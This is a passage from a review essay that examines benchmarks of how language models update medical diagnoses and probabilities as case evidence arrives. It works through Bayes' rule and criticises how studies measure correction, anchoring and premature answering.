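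Fang and colleagues report a different number, the points corrected divided by the points lost. For GPT-5-mini on MedQA this is 20.0 / 1.7, or 11.8, and they put it at 10.6 for the commercial models. The trouble with this ratio is that it also depends on how many first answers were wrong. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, then:

ratio = (correction rate / loss rate) × (1 − *a*) / *a*

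Suppose a model has GPT-5-mini's correction and loss rates but gets only 50% of its first answers right. It will correct 42.6 percentage points and lose 1.1, for a ratio of 38. If it gets 90% right at first, it will correct 8.5 points and lose 2.0, for a ratio of 4.3. The ratio makes the model look nine times better at correcting itself when it starts out worse, even though its correction and loss rates are the same in both cases. The ratio is also unstable, because GPT-5-mini's 1.7 lost points come from only about ten cases.

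Here are five of the models on MedQA, with the two rates worked out from the team's figures:

| Model | First answer right | Points corrected | Points lost | Final answer right | Ratio | Correction rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 20.0 | 1.7 | 94.8% | 11.8 | 85% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 6.2 | 0.6 | 93.2% | 10.3 | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 30.9 | 3.5 | 88.8% | 8.8 | 80% | 6% |
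| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 34.2 | 4.3 | 68.3% | 8.0 | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 9.6 | 16.0 | 29.8% | 0.6 | 15% | 44% |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have similar ratios, but GPT-5-mini corrects 85% of its wrong first answers and Claude corrects 50%. Claude waits longer before answering, so its wrong first answers probably come from harder cases, with less evidence still to come. Its lower correction rate therefore doesn't mean it is worse at revising.

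Claude's waiting left 21.7% of the MedQA cases unanswered, and the accuracies in the table exclude those cases. If they counted as failures, its final accuracy would be about 73%. When the question came last, Claude answered 98% of the time and was right in 91.2% of the cases it answered, so it could have answered most of the cases it left unanswered. But the published instructions don't say which turn is the last, so the model may have been waiting for information that never came.

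Not every model corrects itself as it receives more of the case. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, lost nearly half of its right answers and finished less accurate than it started.

We can also check whether committing early affects a model's final answer, because by the final turn the model has seen the same evidence whether the question came first or last. GPT-5-mini was right 94.8% of the time with the question first and 95.0% with it last, so answering early barely affected its final accuracy. Med42-70B was right 68.3% of the time with the question first and 79.0% with it last, which suggests that it kept some of its wrong early guesses.

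The team concludes that early answering is the main cause of the drop in performance over several turns. GPT-5-mini shows hardly any drop by the end, so its early answers are dangerous mainly if someone acts on them before the rest of the case arrives. That is a real possibility in medicine, since the woman with the headache may take the ibuprofen before she mentions her pregnancy.

I would also be careful with the team's term "self-correction", because the models kept receiving new facts. Most of the corrections are probably ordinary updating on evidence, and the right answer was on the list of options all along. (ROUNDS, a later benchmark, reuses the MINT cases to test whether models can tell evidence from opinion.)

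### Do early laboratory results tempt models to answer?

Fang and colleagues also varied when laboratory results appeared. They spread each of the 249 MedQA cases that include such results over ten turns and put the results at turn 2, 5 or 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5, and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. The team describes laboratory results as a strong lure.

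These figures exaggerate the effect because the model has often already given its first answer by turn 5 or turn 10. A fairer comparison would include only the cases it hasn't yet answered when the results arrive. This part of the analysis also probably rests on only 36 cases, since the three percentages match 27, 5 and 3 out of 36, and the team's breakdown by type of disease fits groups of 25 and 11.

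More importantly, answering sooner did not make the first answers clearly worse:

| First answer right, by position of the results | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.2% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

Some specialties do show large differences. GPT-5-mini's first answers in dermatology were right 55% of the time with early results and 91% with late ones. But in obstetrics and gynaecology, accuracy was lower with late results (48%) than with early ones (65%). These groups are small.

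The paper nevertheless recommends holding back striking evidence until later turns to prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That number seems to come from a different comparison. With the results at turn 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answer was right 69.1% of the time when the question came first and 92.4% of the time when it came last. This 23.3-point difference comes from when the model gets the question. The evidence therefore supports asking for a diagnosis later, but not withholding test results, which could delay treatment in a clinic.

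Answering as soon as a result comes in can also be reasonable. GPT-5-mini did so in 88.0% of cases involving diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests, such as hormone disorders, and in 45.5% of other cases. The rate should be higher for the first group, roughly as it is here, but 45.5% is still high for the second.

### When the model has to find the evidence itself

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) makes the model ask for facts, whereas MINT supplies them all regardless of what the model does. The model starts with a short description of the patient and makes six requests in its own words, one at a time. A program compares the wording of each request with the facts in the patient's record and returns one fact or nothing. After each request, a separate call to the model gives a diagnosis based on the facts so far. The paper's main text names GPT-5.5 as the model,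 but its more detailed appendix names DeepSeek V3.2.

Ling used 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the full record, so it had the medical knowledge to solve them. After three requests it was right in 33.1% of cases, and after six in 42.0%. Ling then showed the model the full record, without the diagnosis, and had it pick out the most useful facts. Given the top three facts, it was right in 73.5% of cases.

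With six diagnoses per case, there are five steps from one diagnosis to the next:

| Diagnosis at the start of the step | Steps | Still the same status | Changed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and a new fact arrived | 330 | 272 (82%) | 58 |
| Wrong, and nothing new arrived | 300 | 300 (100%) | 0 |
| Right | 275 | 259 (94%) | 16 |

In total, 572 of the 630 steps that began with a wrong diagnosis (91%) also ended with one. In MINT, by contrast, GPT-5-mini corrected 85% of its wrong first answers. Much of the difference comes from what was counted in each case.

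MINT compares a model's first answer with its last, and Ling compares each diagnosis with the next. A model can do well on the first measure and appear slow to correct itself on the second. Suppose a model has five more turns after a wrong answer, with a 32% chance of correcting it at each turn. About 85% of wrong answers would be right by the end, even though 68% of the turns that start with a wrong answer would also end with one.

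Ling's figures allow a rough comparison with MINT's. The model was wrong after the first request in 147 of the 181 cases. It stayed wrong after every later request in 95 of these and was right after at least one later request in the other 52 (35%). The 95 cases account for 475 of the 572 wrong steps, because each contributes five.

The 300 steps that added no new information provide little evidence about whether the model updates its judgment. The model kept the same judgment in those steps, as it should when the facts haven't changed.

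These steps don't measure anchoring on an earlier diagnosis either, because each diagnosis comes from a fresh call that doesn't include the previous ones. In MINT, the model has access to its earlier answers, and the stronger models still correct most of their wrong answers.

That leaves a gap between 35% and 85%, and differences in the available evidence probably explain much of it. By the end of a MINT case, the model has every fact and a list of possible answers. Ling's model had no list, and after six requests it had an average of only 3.5 facts, often not the useful ones. In 64.6% of cases, it never obtained the fact it ranked first when it could see the whole record. When Ling compared sets of about two facts each, the model was right 33.1% of the time using facts it had requested and 63.0% using facts it had chosen from the whole record.

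When a useful fact reached a model with a wrong diagnosis, it often helped. The most useful fact in the record led to a correct diagnosis in 23 of 38 such steps, facts ranked second or third in 20 of 53, and facts ranked fourth to sixth in 10 of 68. A good diagnostician would also respond more to more informative facts, but in 15 of the 38 steps where the most useful fact arrived, the diagnosis remained wrong.

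Ling tested this more directly by adding the missing top-ranked fact to cases where the answer was wrong after three requests. In one experiment, this corrected 19 of 114 cases, while adding an unrelated fact from the same record corrected 6. In a later experiment with a somewhat different selection of cases, the missing fact corrected 45 of 95 and an unrelated fact corrected 10. Both experiments show that the missing fact matters, but nearly the same change corrected 17% of cases in the first and 47% in the second, so neither rate is a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

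Ling concludes that models recognise useful evidence when they see it but fail to seek it out. One of the paper's cases suggests that the matching program is partly responsible for this failure. A 22-year-old man has a painful, swollen ring finger from a torn tendon, an injury called jersey finger because it happens when a player's finger catches in an opponent's shirt. When the model asked about the finger's range of motion, the program returned the tenderness it had already reported, although the record noted that he couldn't bend the fingertip. The model later asked about fever and any injury, and the program returned nothing, although the record described the finger catching in the jersey. When the model requested a blood count, the program returned a blood pressure reading. The model finally diagnosed an infected joint.

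A real patient would have answered the question about the injury. Ling tried replacing free-text requests with a menu of 103 items, and accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with either method on a subset of 120 cases. But the menu choices went through the same matching program, so this result doesn't rule out the program as a cause. Models are probably worse at finding evidence than at using it, as Johri and colleagues' conversations also suggested, but Ling's figures are likely to overstate the problem.

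### When the right answer is missing

A model can also commit too early by picking an answer when none of the listed options is correct. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five leading models on 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to pick the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models still picked an answer about 70% of the time on average. On MedQA, the rate ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7.

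The team then added a safety instruction telling the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average fell to 48%. Grok 3 improved most on MedQA, falling from 75% to 29%, but it also became less accurate on the intact questions. The other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on those questions, but the instruction was still far from a full solution for them.

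These errors are better described as failures to abstain than as premature closure, the term Handler and colleagues use, because the model was given the whole case and only the right option was missing. The wording may also have contributed, since an instruction to pick the best answer encourages the model to choose the least bad one.

Their second test comes closer to measuring premature closure. It uses messages from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. For 181 of the messages, physicians had judged that a good answer needed more context, although nothing suggested danger. A question about taking ibuprofen for a mild headache would belong to this group. The models answered without asking for that context in 73% to 96% of cases. When a message lacked context but might be urgent, they failed to escalate appropriately in only 5% to 36% of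 cases. Across all 861 HealthBench questions in the study, a safety instruction lowered the rate of premature closure by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

### A second diagnosis, or a more exact one

New evidence can add a diagnosis without replacing the first. The woman with the headache could have both migraine and pre-eclampsia, so a model that correctly identified the migraine would still need to add pre-eclampsia.

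*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) had six models interview simulated patients who each had one to four conditions. The models could ask up to 20 questions per interview, and none found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of cases. Having several conditions explains only part of the difficulty. Even when the patient had a single condition, GPT-5.6 found the exact answer in just 27% of interviews on one of the two sets of cases. Models often named the right condition but added wrong ones, which this strict score counts as a failure.

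To study the second diagnosis in a more controlled way, the team created patients with two equally severe conditions and opened each interview with findings from one of them. GPT-5.6 identified that condition about twice as often as the other. In a related experiment, the model found the other condition 37% of the time when the opening symptoms belonged only to the first condition, and 51% of the time when they belonged to both.

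Making the model ask more questions didn't solve the problem. After 20 questions, it had found an average of only 1.3 of the two conditions, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. Kesmen and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the opening findings. It differs from the anchoring in Newman-Toker's vasculitis case because here the first diagnosis is correct and the model should keep it.

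Sometimes the first diagnosis is correct but too general. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) introduces OncoRounds, a benchmark that follows 20 patients with blood cancers through three rounds, from the first visit to the final treatment plan. In each round, 32 models requested test results one at a time and then gave a diagnosis.

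In OncoRounds, 111 of the 323 diagnoses that weren't fully right in the first round were fully right in the third, a correction rate of 34%. Of the 307 that were fully right in the first round, 156 no longer were by the third, a loss rate of 51%. This loss rate can't be compared directly with GPT-5-mini's 2% in MINT, because the reference answer in OncoRounds becomes more specific as results come in, while the correct answer in MINT stays the same.

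In one case, 29 models were right in the first round, but 26 of them later dropped to partial credit. They correctly changed their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute myeloid leukaemia, but by then the reference answer also included the exact subtype and its genetic risk group. Across all cases, the share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. Few models abandoned a correct diagnosis. More often they failed to refine it, which can still harm a patient because the subtype often determines the treatment.

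Part of the reason is that the models requested only 26% of the available information in the third round, when the genetic results came in, compared with about 57% in each of the first two. Models that requested more of the information also tended to be more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. That doesn't prove that requesting more would fix the problem, because stronger models may be better at both.

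## Do models shift their probabilities by the right amount?

The experiments so far marked each diagnosis as right or wrong. Doctors also act on probabilities, since a woman with a 47% chance of pre-eclampsia needs different care from one with a 15% chance. A model can name the right diagnosis throughout a case and still change its probability too much or too little after each finding. Measuring this error requires knowing how much the probability should have changed.

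### One update, worked through

Suppose 1,000 women come to a clinic with the same complaint, and 100 of them have a certain disease. Before any examination, each woman's probability of having it is 10%. A doctor then looks for a finding that occurs in 40% of women with the disease and 5% of women without it. The doctor finds it in 40 of the 100 women who have the disease and 45 of the 900 who don't. Of the 85 women with the finding, 40 (47%) have the disease.

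Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the head count. It works with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence. It is how common the finding is among people with the disease, divided by how common it is among people without it. Here it is 40% / 5%, or 8. The rule is:

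new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 0.111 × 8 = 0.889. The new probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.889 / 1.889 = 47%.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Suppose one of the women with the finding then tests negative. If a negative result is a fifth as common in women with the disease as in women without it, its ratio is 0.2. Her odds of having the disease fall from 0.889 to 0.889 × 0.2 = 0.178, a probability of 15%.

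Now suppose a model also starts at 10% but moves only to 30% after the first finding. It covered 20 of the 37 percentage points it should have, or 54%. Percentage points are a poor scale for this, though, because the same evidence moves them by different amounts. A finding with a ratio of 8 takes one patient from 10% to 47% and another from 90% to 99%. On the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the finding always adds the same amount, ln 8 = 2.08. The model's move from 10% to 30% takes its log-odds from −2.20 to −0.85, so:

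share of the warranted shift = 1.35 / 2.08 = 65%

A model that jumped from 10% to 80% would have covered 172% of the warranted shift. Testers shouldn't simply average these shares over many findings, because a model that covers 30% half the time and 170% the other half would average a perfect 100%. The share can't be calculated for a finding that should change nothing, because the warranted shift is zero, so the tester can only report how far the model moved.

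### What the order of the findings should do

If the negative test comes first, the woman's probability falls from 10% to 2%, and the finding then raises it to 15%. The final probability is the same in either order because the likelihood ratios multiply to the same product. A tester can therefore present the same findings in two orders and check that the final probabilities match, without knowing the likelihood ratios.

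Passing this test is weak evidence that a model updates correctly. A model that answers 10% regardless of the findings will pass, as will one that uses the wrong likelihood ratio for each finding but uses the same one every time. Failing is more informative, provided the order carries no information of its own. A normal blood pressure followed by a high one suggests that a woman is getting worse, while the reverse suggests that she is recovering. The tester therefore has to attach a time to each reading, so that presenting the readings in a different order doesn't change the patient's history.

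Findings that aren't independent cause a different problem. Two high blood pressure readings taken a minute apart give almost the same information. If each has a ratio of 8 on its own, multiplying by 8 twice raises the woman's probability from 10% to 88%. But once the doctor knows the first reading, a high second one is likely whether or not the woman has the disease, so its ratio might be only 1.2. The correct probability would then be 52%.

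The final probability should still be 52% whichever reading comes first. The effect of each reading depends on the order, because the first has a likelihood ratio of 8 and the second has a ratio of 1.2. A tester will mark a correct model wrong if they expect a finding to have the same effect in every position, or if they multiply the stand-alone ratios and expect 88%.

### Scoring against a panel of experts

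Most findings in medicine have no good likelihood ratio. Medical educators instead use the script concordance test, which asks experts how much a finding matters. Each question gives a short case (the vignette), a hypothesis and a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

The credit for a rating is the number of panel experts who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular rating. Suppose the vignette describes the pregnant woman with a headache and flashing lights, the hypothesis is pre-eclampsia, and the new finding is that she has had migraines with flashing lights since her teens. Of ten experts, six choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. An answer of −1 earns 1 point, 0 earns 0.5 and −2 earns 0.17.

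Even a good doctor won't get full marks on this test. Someone who answers like a randomly chosen member of that panel will average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.77, so a score of 68% is much better here than it would be on a licensing exam.

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gave language models 750 of these questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). That preprint covers four models. The published version, which appeared in *NEJM AI* later in 2025, covers ten, and these are the overall scores of five of them as listed in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians:

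| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The fair comparison is exam by exam, because the human answers are spread over the ten datasets and a group's overall score would depend on which exams its members took.

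The models also overused the ends of the scale and often treated a finding as informative when it should have changed nothing. The scoring heavily penalises answers that are too extreme. In the migraine example, a model that answers −2 earns only 0.17 despite getting the direction right, while a model that ignores the finding earns 0.5.

McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, and they may be right, but the models might instead be using the scale differently. "Much less likely" has no numerical definition, so a panel of physicians might rate a drop from 47% to 15% as −1 while a model rates the same drop as −2. Asking the models for a percentage before and after each finding would show whether they shift their probabilities too far or just choose more extreme ratings.

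PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. In the table, three models that reason before answering scored below GPT-4o, which does not, but o3 also reasons before answering and ranked first.

### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced all five of these models, and there are few results on their successors. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a suite that includes the public script concordance questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the part of the suite with checkable answers, but that ranking combines 19 benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the model handles new findings.

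The revised version of *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. Its script concordance questions are based on the records of 194 real emergency patients. Each case has several steps, and at each step the model rates how a new finding affects a diagnosis and then ranks all the candidate diagnoses. Two emergency physicians independently rated the same 787 items, and a third settled their disagreements.

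The team measured agreement with the physicians' ratings using a weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. This measure penalizes a one-point miss a quarter as much as an answer of +2 when the physicians said −2. For the final ranking of diagnoses, the team used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Model | Agreement on updates (kappa) | Final ranking (correlation) | Ratings other than 0 |
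|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.610 | 429 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.634 | 354 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.627 | 323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.602 | 418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.573 | 737 |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.443 | 672 |

The two physicians' final rankings had a correlation of 0.766 with each other, so the models were still some way behind. The models were also compared with a consensus, which is an easier target than one colleague's opinion because it is less erratic.

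Extra reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.2. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated evidence as meaningful far more often, and its rankings got worse. The tendency to react to every finding therefore seems to vary by model, and these results don't support attributing it to reasoning in general.

Mehandru and colleagues also gave the models the physicians' written reasons for each step, which raised GPT-5.2's kappa from 0.677 to 0.795. They think this suggests that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to update with it. But the reasons may give away the answer. For example, one physician wrote that pulmonary embolism doesn't usually cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis".

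Contrary to the pattern in Laban and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5.2 put the right diagnosis first more often when the findings came step by step (69.6% of cases) than when it got everything at once (61.3%). Rating each hypothesis along the way may have made the model weigh evidence it would otherwise have skipped.

### Is the panel right?

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. In ER-Reason, the two physicians gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The choice of panel also matters, and *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* (Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues, 2020) studied how far the experience of panel members affects the results. The attending physicians in McCoy's comparison are the people most like the panel, so a test of similarity to the panel favours them.

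Studies in which clinicians estimate percentages give a stronger reason for doubt. In a 2021 survey in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Morgan and colleagues asked 553 practitioners to estimate the probability of disease in short cases, before and after a test. After a positive mammogram, the typical estimate for breast cancer was 50%, when the evidence supported 3–9%. After a positive chest X-ray, the typical estimate for pneumonia was 95%, when the evidence supported 46–65%. The practitioners' estimates were already too high before the tests, so an inaccurate final estimate doesn't necessarily mean they updated badly.

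In a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases. In all five, its estimates were closer to the evidence than the clinicians' were, both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, its estimates were closer in only some of the cases. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the comparison shows that a model can disagree with physicians because it is closer to the truth, and it would lose marks for this on a script concordance test.

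This doesn't mean that the models McCoy and colleagues tested updated correctly. If physicians also overreact to positive findings, a model that reacts even more strongly is further from Bayes' rule than its score indicates.

### Coins, films and urgency labels

Testers can do without a panel if they invent a world in which they know every probability. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, did this with a biased coin. The model sees 100 flips, one per turn, and after each flip it has to predict the next. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after *t* flips, *h* of them heads, is:

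(*h* + 1) / (*t* + 2)

After six heads in eight flips, that is 7/10, or 70%.

The team tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all small or old by current standards. Most shifted their probabilities in the right direction as the flips accumulated, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

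The way the team measured belief may explain part of this overshoot. They asked the model to predict the next flip, heads or tails, and recorded the probability it gave each option as its next word, rather than asking for a percentage. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best guess for any single flip is heads. A model trained to give correct answers might therefore give the word "heads" a probability of 95%, even if it would say, when asked, that the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

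The same problem could affect their test with film ratings. The model saw 50 ratings from an unknown user and descriptions of four types of user. It had to work out the user's type and give the chances of each possible rating for one more film. Samanta and colleagues scored the distance from the exact answer, from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for no overlap. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance for the user's type fell from 61.4 to 45.4, but the distance for the next rating rose from 28.1 to 53.0. In medicine, a similar result would be a larger model identifying the disease more accurately but forecasting its complications less accurately.

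A model that put nearly all its probability on the most likely rating would also produce a large distance, even if that rating were a sensible guess. The exact calculation also used the full spread of each type's ratings, while the models saw only the averages. Because of this advantage, Samanta and colleagues treat the exact calculation as an upper bound.

They also tested how models judge medical urgency, using 100 cases, each labelled emergency, urgent, observation or routine. When the simulated patient described the symptoms accurately, the models recognised nearly every emergency but also rated 54% to 95% of the urgent cases as emergencies. Smaller models tended to rate observation cases as urgent, while larger ones tended to rate them as routine.

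The team compares this with the coin results because the larger models again go to the extremes. The comparison is loose, since no one can calculate an exact probability for these cases. Rating an urgent case as an emergency may be deliberate caution, but downgrading a patient who needs observation to routine is under-triage, which is harder to justify.

Five of the seven models gave the correct label a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower after talking to the patient than after reading the same facts. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

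### Similar beliefs, different decisions

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the order test to real medical cases in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. Their benchmark, MedEVM, splits 1,050 published case reports into an average of 26 observations each and lists ten possible diagnoses per case. After each observation, the model either waits or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case. The team also measures the probability the model assigns to each of the ten diagnoses, posing the question in a copy of the conversation so that it doesn't affect what follows.

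Every case has a marked turn at which the evidence first singles out the right diagnosis. Three language models chose this turn independently, and the team kept only cases where all three chose the same turn. People checked only some of the marked turns.

Feng and colleagues then reordered the observations before the marked turn. By that turn, the model has the same facts in either order. Across the nine models they tested, the share of cases in which the outcome changed ranged from 29.0% to 52.9%.

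That apparent failure doesn't isolate the effect of order, because many models answer before the marked turn, when the two orders have given them different facts. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which a model waited until the marked turn both times. In those cases, the average distance between its two sets of probabilities was only 0.009 to 0.044, where 0 means identical. With two possible diagnoses, giving one of them 80% in one order and 70% in the other produces a distance of about 0.01.

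The models that waited came fairly close to passing, although a low average could hide a few large swings. Even in these cases, the outcomes often differed. The order of the evidence seems to affect the probabilities less than it affects whether a model acts on them, which can matter just as much to a patient.

(Even the order of the answer options can matter. When Warner and colleagues shuffled them on one small benchmark, Grok 4's score varied by 0.11, compared with 0.02 when the order stayed fixed.)

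A repeated finding should have a likelihood ratio of 1 because the doctor already knows it, and so should a sentence unrelated to the illness. Feng and colleagues compared the models' next responses after each kind of addition and found that they differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Some of this may be random variation between runs, but the upper end of the range is still high for two additions that shouldn't change the models' probabilities.

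MedEVM also inserted misleading findings that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. Accuracy was up to 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. This drop is harder to call an error, because if a finding really does favour the wrong diagnosis, Bayes' rule also raises the probability of that diagnosis, and raises it more when the finding is stronger. MedEVM has no likelihood ratios, so it can't show whether the models shifted their probabilities too far.

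Misleading findings still drew the models towards a wrong diagnosis when inserted after the marked turn, when the earlier evidence should already have ruled out every diagnosis but the correct one. This is more suspicious than the same shift at an earlier turn. But medical evidence seldom excludes a disease completely, and a careful physician might also reconsider after a strong new finding.

MedEVM's clearest results concern timing. Here are four of the models with their reasoning mode off and on. Accuracy counts only the cases they answered:

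| Model | Answered too early, off | Answered too early, on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Random guessing among ten options gives 10% accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored barely above that, so it was probably answering after almost no evidence. Qwen3-32B scored nearly as low with reasoning enabled, although it got 59.2% right without it. These low scores might reflect a loss of medical knowledge or a tendency to answer whenever prompted.

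The probabilities support the second explanation. In cases still open at the marked turn, the models assigned the right diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. These averages exclude cases a model had already answered, which leaves only about nine for Qwen3-8B. For models that waited more often, the averages are decent evidence that the models had the necessary knowledge.

Feng and colleagues blocked every answer before the marked turn, which raised accuracy by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points on the cases that models had answered too early. A hospital couldn't do this, because nobody marks the right turn in advance, so the team built a system that makes the model justify each diagnosis. The system looks up findings that separate similar diseases, and a separate call to the model checks the evidence and has to quote it exactly. Without this system, reordering the evidence changed 28.5%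 to 44.5% of diagnoses in the five models they tried, compared with 0.9% to 4.5% with it.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 34.2% to 85.3% accuracy. Its main problem had been waiting too long, since it never answered 59.8% of the cases on its own. (It was also one of the three models that marked the turns.)

### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

If models are unreliable at updating probabilities, a program could do the updating instead. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. At each turn, a language model lists five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each and proposes follow-up questions. The system asks the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. After the patient answers, the system uses Bayes' rule to combine the earlier probabilities with the new evidence.

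The team tested MedClarify on 469 cases with simulated patients. At first, the system was given only the patient's basic details and main symptom. It was right 5.7 percentage points more often than a simpler system that also asked questions. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the simpler system.

Bayes' rule doesn't account for all of that improvement, because MedClarify also asks different questions and deliberately softens its probabilities after each update. The softening alone makes an overconfident system look better. The prompt may have made the model overconfident, because it calls for a score of at least 0.9 for any diagnosis the model predicts is correct.

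The softening divides the log-odds by 1.1 after every turn. If the next turn starts from the softened result, older evidence loses weight, and a finding from the first of ten turns keeps only 39% of its weight by the end. The system would then fail the order test. In the earlier worked case, the final probability would be 17% with the positive finding first and 22% with the negative test first, when both should be 15%.

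A bigger question is how the system estimates the likelihoods, meaning how common an answer is among patients with each disease. Wong and colleagues give the formula but don't explain this step. If the system relies on the language model for these estimates, the model's errors still affect the result. Suppose the model estimates that the finding in the worked case occurs in 10% of women without the disease, when the true figure is 5%. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 4, and correct arithmetic raises the probability from 10% to 31%, almost exactly the same result as the model that updated too little.

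New confidence scores would be a poor substitute for likelihoods. The model bases them on the whole case, including earlier facts, so multiplying them by the earlier probabilities would count those facts twice.

*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the likelihoods from data. Its system, CaRDI, counts how often patients with each disease gave each answer in training records. On 490 test cases from DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients, CaRDI reached about 96% accuracy after fewer than four questions on average. Accuracy was almost the same with three different language models (96.1%, 96.7% and 96.4%), so it probably comes mostly from the counts.

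Counting works well there because the many records list the same findings in the same form for every patient. Few hospitals have similar records for rare diseases or for symptoms that patients describe in their own words. CaRDI also assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known. It would therefore make the mistake described earlier, treating two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart as independent evidence and arriving at 88% when the right answer is 52%.

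Moving the arithmetic outside the model also doesn't stop earlier judgments from influencing later ones. MedClarify prompts the model to try to rule out diseases from its previous list, so the old diagnoses can affect the new scores before Bayes' rule is applied. Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care experiments measure that kind of influence directly by changing only the earlier estimate that the model sees.

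## How much does a model's earlier assessment distort its next one?

Zeng and Zhang gave a model the same patient's records twice, once with its previous estimate and once without. Nothing else differed, so any difference in its answers comes from the previous estimate. In a second experiment, they replaced that estimate with numbers they chose, and in a third, they kept the estimate fixed while changing the patient's condition.

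### The same patient, with and without the last estimate

The data come from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records from Boston. Zeng and Zhang took 1,000 intensive-care stays in which doctors first put the patient on a ventilator 12 to 72 hours after admission. They matched each to a stay without ventilation by a patient of the same sex and similar age in the same kind of unit. They set checkpoints, which they call snapshots, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours and dropped any that came after ventilation began. That left 6,580 snapshots from 2,000 patients.

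At each snapshot, the model used vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk that the patient would go on a ventilator within the next 24 hours. In the version with history, it also received its assessment from the previous snapshot and had to keep or revise it. That assessment contained a description of the patient's breathing, a percentage risk, and the evidence on each side. The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

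The first snapshot of each stay has no predecessor, which leaves 4,580 for the comparison. Seeing the previous estimate changed the new one by 14.9 percentage points on average, mostly upwards. The new estimate ended up further from what happened to the patient in 46.20% of cases, closer in 30.28%, and the same distance away in the rest. The asymmetry score is the difference between harmful and helpful changes, divided by their sum:

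(46.20 − 30.28) / (46.20 + 30.28) = 0.208

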